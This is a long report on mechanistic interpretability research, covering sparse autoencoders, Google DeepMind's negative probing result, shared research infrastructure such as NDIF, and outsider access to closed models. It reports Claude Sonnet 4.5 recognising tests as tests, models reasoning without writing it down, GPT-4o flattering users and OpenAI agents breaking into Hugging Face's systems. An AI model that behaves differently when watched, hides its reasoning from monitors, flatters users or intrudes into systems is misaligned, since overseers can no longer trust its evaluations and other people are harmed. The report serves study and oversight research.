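Hoagy Cunningham and his co-authors, working outside the companies, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models at about the same time as Anthropic. The method would probably have spread even if Anthropic had published nothing, but Anthropic probably made it spread faster, especially after showing in 2024 that SAEs also worked on a commercial model.

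Anthropic's influence is easiest to trace at Google DeepMind, whose mechanistic interpretability team began publishing collections of small results "inspired by" Anthropic's regular updates. In one collection, the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

Much of the work that followed tried to build better autoencoders. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, dealt with a side effect of the penalty that keeps features sparse. Suppose a model's activations are exactly 5 units along one feature's direction. The SAE pays (5 − f)² for inaccuracy and λf for using the feature, and the total is smallest when

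f = 5 − λ/2

With λ = 1, the SAE gives the feature a strength of 4.5, and it understates every other active feature in the same way. The Gated SAE decides whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is, and penalizes only the first decision. It rebuilt activations more accurately than earlier designs at the same sparsity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites four papers from 2024 and 2025 that introduced new designs.

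These designs competed mainly on accuracy and sparseness because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with. But an SAE can improve on both measures without becoming more useful for understanding the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team at Google DeepMind was trying to improve such scores.

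### Google DeepMind's negative result

The team then tried SAEs on a task that people cared about for other reasons. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well SAEs helped detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. They compared probes that used a few SAE features with an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations at one layer.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of an unfamiliar kind. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying, and the test used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely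 to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

The table gives some results as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Probe | Prompts like those in training | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | Just over 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse; could not fit even the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |
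| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower than on the activations | 0.048 lower than on the activations |

Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The last row suggests the SAE discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but did matter on new ones.

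The SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. One of the best features for separating the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless set contained questions. They removed this clue and others like it before the comparison. The linear probe would probably have learned the same false clues, so part of its success was due to the SAEs.

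Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs did worse. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. They said this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other researchers had also reported failures in steering models and in removing knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on a wide variety of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes won only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when data were scarce. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues recalled that they had wanted the SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

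Anthropic researchers found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Their probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach did not consistently beat a more flexible ordinary probe.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. The criticism also applied to the team itself, which had released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs, the year before.

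### Influence in both directions

University researchers followed the companies into SAEs and out again, but they also helped test them. Max Tegmark of MIT co-wrote the paper on probing datasets with Kantamneni, Nanda and others. The linear probe that beat the SAEs and the insistence on proper baselines both came from an older tradition of university research.

Researchers at companies and universities also write some of the field's formal plans together. The review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues had six authors from Apollo Research, including both lead authors. Three more were at Anthropic, two were at Google DeepMind, and others came from universities including Harvard and Northeastern.

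Research on SAEs continued after Google DeepMind's retreat. Nanda still considers them good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, examined whether SAEs beat random baselines. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson described a new kind of SAE they had developed through the Anthropic Fellows Program.

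By then many people had lost confidence in the features. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to seemingly unrelated text. These problems gave researchers reasons to change course regardless of which company was in fashion.

### From full understanding to useful problems

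In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further and gave up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal. Smith, Nanda and their six co-authors were disappointed by the field's progress towards it, including their own. Most existing techniques struggled when large models reasoned at length and carried out tasks in complicated settings, which was the behaviour that now mattered. But these more capable models let researchers study problems that had previously been hypothetical.

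Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, the model scored a perfect 0%. It turned out that Sonnet often recognised the tests as tests, so its good behaviour there said little about how it would act elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

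v = h_test − h_real

h′ = h − v

Here h is the model's activations at a chosen point, and v is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". When the researchers subtracted v, Sonnet seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and they could go back to measuring its behaviour. Nanda pointed out that this took a single subtraction, and that years of work on complete understanding had contributed nothing to it.

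Nanda's team now starts from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as getting a model to behave as it would outside a test. It then picks a "proxy task" that researchers can measure today. One such task is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Another is to prevent a model from becoming broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, without changing those examples. The team tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks the team tries to find a way to test what they have found.

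In the announcement, Smith and his co-authors also openly called on more people in companies and universities to work this way, provided they shared the team's goals. This is harder for university groups than it seems. The subtraction takes almost no compute, but it requires the activations of a model capable enough to recognise a test, so outsiders have to wait for an open model that can do so. Nanda's team has also been looking through records of Gemini 3's training, which outsiders can't do at all. If the field chooses its problems from the behaviour of the newest models, it will depend more on the companies, even if its methods come to need less compute.

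### The case for trying to understand everything

David Bau responded to the pragmatic turn by arguing that some questions are worth asking before anyone can name a use for them. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, has since given a different reason to continue, that full understanding may be much closer than the pragmatists think. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* collects Cammarata's October 2026 claims and other people's reactions to them.

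Cammarata had helped persuade the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One famous example was a neuron that responded to images of cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When he looked at the images again and asked what they had in common, he concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. He now thinks most such neurons have one central meaning from which related ones branch off. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

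In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, leaving 2 to 4% unexplained. He reported similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

He compares the work to a jigsaw, in which each piece placed limits where the others can go. On this view, mapping the whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept, such as deception, from neurons that nobody understands. Proxy tasks could then be misleading, because a half-finished map might do no better than a linear probe on any task people try, even if the finished map would do far better.

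People could use this argument to defend any method that keeps failing. Smith and colleagues had already considered a version of it for SAEs. They accepted that no single failure proves much, since the task may have been badly chosen, but they argued that a real breakthrough should produce at least a few convincing successes early on. Cammarata's neurons should face the same comparison with simple baselines that SAEs faced.

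So far the evidence is preliminary, and it comes from a company that sells interpretability. Mowshowitz considers the work important but overstated, and warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons explained, because the two figures measure different things. Some people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability compared the work to great moments in scientific history. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of SAEs for GPT-4, was among the specialists who reportedly found it merely fine. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is more hopeful, but acknowledges that Cammarata could be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them. Even with a description of every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce a lie.

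If Cammarata is right, a few company researchers misread some neurons in an image classifier, and much of the field, including universities, then spent years on tools to separate concepts that mostly did not need separating. Anyone with enough computing power can check the claim, because Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team announced its own change of focus in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, he wrote, the team had shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

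One reason was that people may soon learn less from what models write. Developers now monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning takes place only in a model's activations, someone has to monitor them.

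The other pressure came from the incidents the team helps investigate. People want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

Anthropic's change came a year after Google DeepMind's, but Lindsey's reasons differ in part from Nanda's. Google DeepMind's team wrote mostly about the disappointing results of ambitious research, whereas Lindsey stressed that the need for practical results had grown. Events inside the companies may therefore have mattered more than one team's influence on the other. The two teams talk to each other, though, and each must have known what the other was doing.

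Lindsey's team still does basic science. It studies how models think and how the effects of training generalise to new situations, and it describes this at several levels of detail instead of always starting from the smallest parts. At both companies, the long attempt to take a network apart completely and explain how the pieces fit together is no longer the main aim. Outsiders can take up that work on open models, but they can hardly join in the investigations, which depend on closed models and on records of what those models did.

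### Potts's advice to do the opposite

Christopher Potts had recommended almost the opposite in August 2025. In his essay on sceptical views of interpretability, he advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He wanted deeper theory, studies of things people really care about, and more cases in which interpretability improves models. He hoped this would win over sceptical colleagues and bring more of them into the field.

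Potts thinks interpretability has already improved models more often than sceptics admit. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to and used it to find one of the best classifiers of its time. Later, researchers who studied how Transformers keep track of word order found better ways to represent it, which helped models handle much longer texts. These are real successes, but Potts counts informal analysis of networks as interpretability, and that definition would include almost any careful diagnosis of a model. His examples therefore provide little evidence about whether circuits or SAEs lead to better models.

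He also mentions, without elaborating, that interpretability is opening up research in linguistics and cognitive science. In the early university tests of whether a network keeps track of a plural subject, for example, researchers wanted to find out how much grammar a system can learn from text alone. The answer matters to linguists whether or not it makes any product safer, and researchers can study this in a small open model.

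The two courses suit different employers because Anthropic, unlike Stanford, has incidents to explain. If everyone followed the companies, few people would work on questions that take longer than 18 months. But most university researchers have never followed them very closely, as the small share of mechanistic work in Calderon and Reichart's count suggests. The companies strongly influence the mechanistic community but have much less influence on the rest of the field.

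### Commercial motives

Amodei has said that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a competitive advantage, which raises the question of whether company teams choose problems that will make money. Lindsey and Smith give safety reasons for their teams' changes. A team seeking profit would probably concentrate instead on making models more capable, or on explaining the models' decisions to customers such as mortgage lenders. Potts, who does want more research that improves models, is a professor.

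Differences between the companies also make profit a weak explanation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sell similar products, but Anthropic wrote most of the mechanistic interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found from the three companies.

Since then, safety research has become more valuable commercially. A company whose model breaks into someone's computers has to reassure customers and regulators, and a cheap, reliable monitor might let it sell a model it would otherwise hold back. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire followed a series of security breaches of this kind. The same project can now serve both safety and profit, so it is hard to infer a team's motives from its choice of topic.

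How a team treats unwelcome results is more informative. Google DeepMind's researchers published evidence that made their own largest release look less useful, and told competitors which simpler method worked better. This is hard to explain as marketing. They risked fairly little by publishing it, though, because SAEs were a research tool that no customer was paying for. Publishing a negative result about a monitor the company advertises would be a harder test of its honesty.

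### Money and students for basic science

Universities are well suited to the research that the companies have made a lower priority, since they are set up for slow work and much of this research can use open models. They will have competition from Goodfire, which is pursuing the complete map of a network with far more engineers than most university groups have, and from Anthropic, which still does basic science.

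Funding could be a bigger problem. Charities worried about AI risk paid for much of the mechanistic interpretability community's growth outside the companies. If they accept Nanda's and Lindsey's arguments, they may prefer projects expected to bring a measurable safety benefit soon, even though they still believe in interpretability. A university group could then lose its grant for work that the companies have left to it.

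There is no sign yet that students are leaving. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop more than doubled between its 2025 and 2026 meetings, though it is unclear from the total how many authors were still trying to understand whole networks. Students may also choose topics that will help them get jobs, and both leading company teams now recruit for safety work that produces results quickly.

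Potts's advice is also practical, because a group that studies grammar in neural networks can apply to ordinary science funders and recruit linguistics students, and neither source depends on what Anthropic works on next.

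## Shared models and tools for researchers outside the companies

A university group that studies grammar in a language model needs a model whose internals it can inspect, software for changing the activations and, if the model is large, a machine with many GPUs. It can now get all of these free, though from several suppliers. Non-profits publish models together with their training data, and companies publish models, sometimes with interpretability tools they have trained for those models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the public service that David Bau directs, can provide the machine.

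### How an experiment reaches the model

Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, the programming library used in the experiment where changing three neurons switched Llama's answer from "truth" to "lie". That experiment takes about a dozen lines of ordinary Python. The researcher names the model, picks out the MLP in layer 16 and opens a block of code marked "remote". Inside the block, she sets the three neurons to 10 and tells NNsight to save the model's output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote the block in three lines, compared with six for the same change in plain PyTorch, which NNsight extends.

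In the design the paper describes, NNsight records these lines as an intervention graph before running them. This graph is a plan of the experiment that the researcher can store in a file or send to another computer. The model's calculation is also a graph, in which each operation takes in values and produces a new one. The intervention graph connects to it through "getters", which copy a value out of the model's calculation, and "setters", which put a value back in. In the Llama example, a getter fetches the activations in layer 16, the experiment changes three of them to 10, and a setter puts the altered list back. A second getter fetches the final output.

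These connections must not form a loop. A researcher cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because the model calculates layer 5 before layer 20. She can instead save the value from one run and insert it in a second, as in activation patching.

NDIF's server keeps the model in memory, runs the experiment's operations at the marked points, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The amount of data depends on the researcher's code. In the published Llama example, the server returns a score for each of about 128,000 tokens at every position in the prompt, roughly a megabyte in total, and the researcher's computer then finds the highest score. If the researcher moved that step inside the block, the server could return a single number.

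NNsight has since changed. According to NDIF's *nnsight* documentation for version 0.6.2, the library now runs the researcher's code in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs an activation and continues once the model has calculated it. Instead of the rule against loops, the library now requires code to request activations in the order the model calculates them. Code that asks for layer 5 and then for layer 2 fails, because the model has already passed layer 2. Researchers now work with actual values instead of placeholders, which should make errors easier to trace. *vLLM-Lens*, which presents a rival tool, reports difficulty debugging intervention graphs.

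### Why sharing one copy is cheaper

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of ten H100 processors. On an ordinary research cluster, each group reserves its own processors and loads its own copy of the model. The processors then sit idle while the group reads its results and corrects its code.

Suppose ten groups each reserve an eight-GPU machine for an eight-hour day, but each group's experiments use the model for only 20 minutes. At $3 per GPU-hour, the ten reservations cost $1,920. The experiments take three hours and 20 minutes in total, so they would all fit on one machine, which costs $192 for the day.

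Sharing a model is safe only if one user's experiment cannot disturb another's. In the published design, NDIF's server accepts only operations on an approved list and gives nobody direct access to the weights. Researchers can instead test the effect of different weights by making the corresponding change to the activations. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, lets researchers attach any code they like to a model, so each researcher needs a separate copy, which few universities could afford for a very large model.

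Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on NDIF and on a dedicated machine, using 32 prompts and a family of models with between 125 million and 66 billion weights. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the dedicated machine but was negligible on NDIF, where the models were already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, but NDIF was still faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

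They also tested Petals, a system that spreads a large model over computers contributed by its users. Petals and NDIF took about the same time to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then receive them back.

The developers tested their own system, but the results are easy to believe because they follow from where the data has to travel. The tests do not measure how long researchers wait when many want the same model. NDIF has little speed advantage for small models, and a group with one good GPU may prefer to work locally.

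### NDIF in 2026

Northeastern University (2024) announced in May that the US National Science Foundation had granted it $9 million for NDIF. NSF gave the size of the models as one reason. Many have more than 100 billion weights, and most academics lack the computers to run them.

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. A June 2026 copy of its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six with four older A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. It marks the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights as "hot", and the 405-billion-weight Llama and 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 as "warm".

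"Hot" presumably means a model is loaded and ready. The eight H200s together have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. The large Llama needs 810 gigabytes and DeepSeek R1 needs at least 671, even at one byte per weight, so the machine cannot hold both at once. NDIF therefore probably loads whichever one a researcher requests. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists smaller models, including an image generator, and offers to load others on demand.

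Researchers can study these models in ways that commercial services don't allow, but Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. A group that wants to study the strongest open model of late 2026 may still have to find its own hardware to run it.

NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free access key to anyone who registers. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, however, the publicly funded computers are for researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't program can run some experiments in a web browser through Workbench.

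NDIF says that it and NNsight have supported more than 110 published papers. NNsight also runs on researchers' own computers, so the count does not show how many papers needed the shared machines. The count still suggests that the software has spread well beyond Bau's laboratory.

### Models with a training history

Most interpretability methods need only a finished model. Researchers who want to study how the model developed also need checkpoints from its training, and often the training data.

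The non-profit EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023 for interpretability research. They have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, and EleutherAI trained them on the same public text in the same order, saving 154 checkpoints of each. Ai2, another non-profit, publishes the training data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models, which by 2025 had up to 32 billion weights.

A researcher can use checkpoints to find out when a circuit forms. To study induction heads, she could give every checkpoint a string of random tokens repeated once. A model without working induction heads should predict the second copy about as poorly as the first. At some checkpoint, its predictions on the second copy become much better, and she can check whether the circuit's two attention heads start working together at the same point. She could then switch them off to test whether they cause the improvement.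 These tests take little compute, but all 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model take up about 3.7 terabytes. She could avoid storing them by using NDIF, which offers to load checkpoints on demand.

Access to a model's training data helps researchers separate memory from other abilities. When a model continues "Ada" with "Lovelace", it may have copied the name from earlier in the prompt or learned it in training. A researcher who can search the training data can choose names that never appear in it, so the model can't have learned them there.

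With both resources, she can also test what caused a behaviour. Suppose a model starts flattering its users halfway through training, and she suspects a collection of fawning product reviews. She could take a checkpoint from before the change and continue training it twice, once with the reviews and once without. If only the copy trained on the reviews starts flattering users, the reviews are a cause. Training a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of text takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per run. Each run would take about 58 hours on one H100 and cost about $175 at $3 an hour.

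Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on the leading closed models, or on most open-weight ones. Outside researchers can run it on Pythia and OLMo, but these are much weaker than the leading models. For example, researchers can trace how Pythia learned to copy a name, but if no Pythia model can recognise when it is being tested, they cannot use Pythia to trace how a model learns to do that.

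### What the companies released

Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases save outside researchers the most computing, because they contain more sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than most universities could afford to train. The first release covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the largest. Most of its SAEs are for the base models, which have not had chat training, but Lieberum and colleagues also included some for the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model.

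Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a much fuller set, covering five sizes of Gemma 3, each before and after chat training. Every layer has SAEs at three places, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. The set also includes transcoders for tracing circuits, and four layers of each model have further SAEs with up to a million features. The developers recommend the larger dictionaries for finding features related to a behaviour and the smallest for circuit tracing, because a large dictionary can greatly increase the computation needed to trace circuits.

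The matched pairs of models are especially useful because they let outsiders compare Gemma 3 before and after chat training, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. However, outsiders can't see the stages in between.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with helping research on hallucinations, secrets held in a model, and safer training. In the hallucination study, researchers found some features that are active when Gemma recognises a name, such as that of a film or an athlete, and others that are active when it does not. When they strengthened the recognition features on an unfamiliar name, the model tended to invent facts instead of declining to answer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote the study, so it was a joint result between the company and outside researchers.

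OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. The release partly addressed Bau and colleagues' complaint that outsiders could not study the internals of an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI published neither the training data nor a set of SAEs, so outsiders had to supply the tools. NDIF lists the smaller model among those it hosts, and Neuronpedia, the website for interpretability tools, featured it in November 2025. This has made gpt-oss easier to study.

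Anthropic's main contribution is circuit-tracer, the code for drawing attribution graphs. Lin explains that Neuronpedia hosts graphs for a small Gemma 2 model alongside Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors can examine the Haiku graphs but cannot make new ones, because that requires access to Haiku's activations.

The code at first supported only a few models. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a version that works with any model in Transformers, the most widely used free library of language models. This version uses NNsight, and the user has to write a short description of how the model's parts correspond to those the program expects. Someone also has to train transcoders for the model.

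Hanna, a university researcher, did much of the work on this version. He and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic used the approach to study Qwen 3, which Anthropic does not own, and found planning in it.

### Community software

Researchers who work on small models have had free tools for longer. TransformerLens, which Nanda and Joseph Bloom introduced in 2022, gives users named points in a language model where they can read or change activations. It converts a model's weights to a standard format, so the same experiment needs fewer changes to run on another model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four libraries on one machine and found that this conversion takes time.

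| Library | Time to load Llama 3.1 8B | Time for activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| pyvene | 5.7 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| NNsight | 6.0 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 seconds | 0.33 seconds |

The extra 15 seconds would rarely matter to someone who loads a model once and works on it all afternoon. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues advise people with their own machines to choose by features and ease of use rather than speed. TransformerLens handles only Transformer language models, while NNsight works with any network written in PyTorch, including image models.

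Neuronpedia lets people examine features without writing code. Its developer, Johnny Lin, open-sourced the site's code in March 2025 and released about four terabytes of data with it, as he announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, also maintains SAELens, a library for training and using sparse autoencoders. By January 2026, Neuronpedia was preparing searchable pages for more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2.

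Companies now commonly release research through Neuronpedia. Anthropic worked with the site on circuit tracing in 2025 and on three further projects by July 2026. One of these, the Assistant Axis, lets visitors compare an ordinary Llama model with a version whose activations are kept within limits meant to preserve its normal assistant character. Visitors can try to push both into harmful or flattering replies. Neuronpedia also runs projects with universities and announced one with the MIT Media Lab in October 2026.

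Running so many models made speed more important. In January the site was using NNsight for several of them. By August it had built its own program, interp-engine, on top of vLLM, a free system for running large models quickly. Lin (2026) reported in *Introducing interp-engine* that it ran the Jacobian lens on DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times as fast as the standard Transformers library, with the same results. He claims over 40 times the throughput for large models of this kind. These are the developer's figures, but he published the test scripts, so others can check them.

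Lin also compared the program's output with that of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those tools. This is a good reason for the field to have several tools that do nearly the same job. If a library reads activations from the wrong place, every paper that relies on it may contain the same mistake, and a researcher who uses only that library is unlikely to notice.

### Who pays

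NDIF is the clearest example of public funding for university interpretability research. Its grant runs from May 2024 through April 2028. HigherGov's copy of the federal grant record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025, up from $1.61 million at the start. About $2.8 million of the announced $9 million was still to come.

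NDIF's $9 million grant is spread over four years, so $2.25 million a year has to cover engineers, training and outreach. NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager, in addition to its five lead professors. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to hire at least five senior engineers at once. An OpenAI executive suggested a price of more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which would pay for over 500 grants the size of NDIF's.

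The grant does not include the full cost of the computers, because NSF pays for the Illinois machines separately. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reports one such award. Researchers in many other sciences use the same machines, so only part of that money supports interpretability.

University groups can also apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that provides computing, data and software. It has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Interpretability projects compete there with every other use of AI. NSF's examples include recognising farm pests and planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and only one, NDIF, is about looking inside language models. The programme relies partly on 28 private contributors, so it is not fully independent of industry.

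Charities fund researchers as well as computers. Six of the researchers on the NNsight paper, including Bau, acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and another had grants through the charity platform Manifund. So even a project with a large government grant drew on some of the same funding sources as the mechanistic interpretability community. Neuronpedia seeks public donations through Decode's *Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more*.

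There seems to be no published total for university interpretability funding in 2025 or 2026. The identifiable public money goes largely to shared computing, which is sensible because one machine can serve many groups. But even when doctoral students have free access to a 405-billion-weight model, their groups still have to find other funding for their salaries.

### What would survive

Some of these resources would outlast their suppliers, though services are less likely to. Bau objects to open-weight models because nobody can recall them, but this is an advantage to a researcher who has built several years of work on one.

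| Resource | Main support | What would remain | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and OLMo | Non-profits | Models, data and checkpoints already published | Stronger models with a full history |
| Gemma Scope and its successor | Google DeepMind | SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 2 and 3 | Tools for later Gemma models |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | The two published models | Newer OpenAI models to study |
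| circuit-tracer | Anthropic and outside developers | The code | Early access to Anthropic's improvements |
| NNsight and TransformerLens | NDIF's team; community developers | The code | Regular updates for new model designs |
| NDIF's computers | NSF | Free software for running a similar service | Free use of very large models |
| Neuronpedia | Decode and its donors | Published code and data | The public website |

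Software is the safest of these shared resources because researchers can switch tools. If work on NNsight stopped, they could move to vLLM-Lens, interp-engine or one of the older libraries, though they would have to rewrite some code. Neuronpedia changed the program behind its own site within a year. But free code still needs upkeep. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM did not support the latest models.

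Trained tools become outdated faster, because an SAE works only with the model whose activations it was trained to reconstruct. By August 2026, Neuronpedia's software supported Gemma 4, a newer family than the one Gemma Scope 2 covers. Google DeepMind's team has cut back its basic research on SAEs, so outsiders cannot count on a third Gemma Scope release. They could train a few SAEs for Gemma 4 themselves, but could hardly train a set covering every layer of every model size.

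Circuit tracing in Gemma 3 can involve four suppliers. Anthropic provides the method and the original code, Google provides the model and its transcoders, NNsight connects the code to the model, and Neuronpedia draws the graph. A researcher who downloads everything can keep working with Gemma 3 even if all four withdraw. But moving to a newer model requires a company to release the weights and someone to pay for new transcoders.

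NDIF could lose its machines before outside researchers lose access to their models. If NSF did not renew the grant after April 2028, one or more universities could run the server software, but they would need at least one machine as large as the one with eight H200s. Renting such a machine for a year at $3 per GPU-hour costs about $210,000, excluding staff to maintain it. A consortium could afford that, but a single laboratory would probably go back to smaller models.

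A general end to open-weight releases would do more lasting damage. Many companies in several countries would probably have to stop releasing models, since outside researchers already use those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as well as American ones. If that happened, existing research could continue, but the gap between open and closed models, now about four months, would keep growing. After two years, outside researchers would be studying models more than two years old, unless Ai2 or another non-profit found the money to train much stronger ones.

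## Giving outsiders access to closed models

NDIF can host only models whose weights it can obtain, so free tools and shared computers do not give outsiders access to the internals of Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's leading models. For closed models like these, outsiders need the owner's permission. Researchers have proposed terms for such access since at least 2023. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to a few outside organisations, mainly to assess safety.

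### What researchers asked for

For their 2023 proposal, Bucknall and Trager classified 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access each kind of work requires. The kinds of work include interpretability, evaluation, alignment and robustness. Robustness research tries to keep AI systems reliable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile.

| Research area | Papers | Papers that used only a programming interface | Access that matters most |
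|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, families of related models, details of training |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | Large amounts of text from the model, families of related models |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing both weights and activations |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | Fine-tuning, gradients, output probabilities |

The interviewees agreed that interpretability needs the most access, but they disagreed about whether a company could provide it without revealing its secrets. One said that, given how little the field currently understands, researchers would need "everything", including full access to the code. Another thought it would be possible to map where a model holds a piece of information without seeing any of the numbers. A more pessimistic researcher expected even such a map to reveal the number and size of the model's components.

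In 2023, outsiders' lack of access to closed models was mostly a future concern, because interpretability researchers worked largely on toy models and their methods were too immature for the largest ones. Company teams have since applied sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing to commercial models, so the lack of access now prevents outsiders from running experiments they would know how to do.

Information about a model can matter as much as access to its internals. One author whom Bucknall and Trager cite attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the model had never been trained this way, so the explanation did not apply.

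Stephen Casper and colleagues applied a similar argument to audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. With white-box access, she can also interpret the model's internals, fine-tune it and attack it more effectively. She can use gradients, for example, to find the changes to a prompt that are most likely to break the safeguards. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code and the results of the company's own tests. They ask auditors to state what access they had, since a clean result means much less if the auditor's access was limited.

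An auditor with more access can run more tests but won't necessarily find more faults. OpenAI had full access to GPT-4o, yet people still noticed the model's flattery by reading its replies. But an auditor who has only the replies cannot look for a fault that the model hides.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have usually tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, that problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It would like to do this work itself, so it has a stake in companies adopting the proposal.

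### Anthropic's agreement with METR

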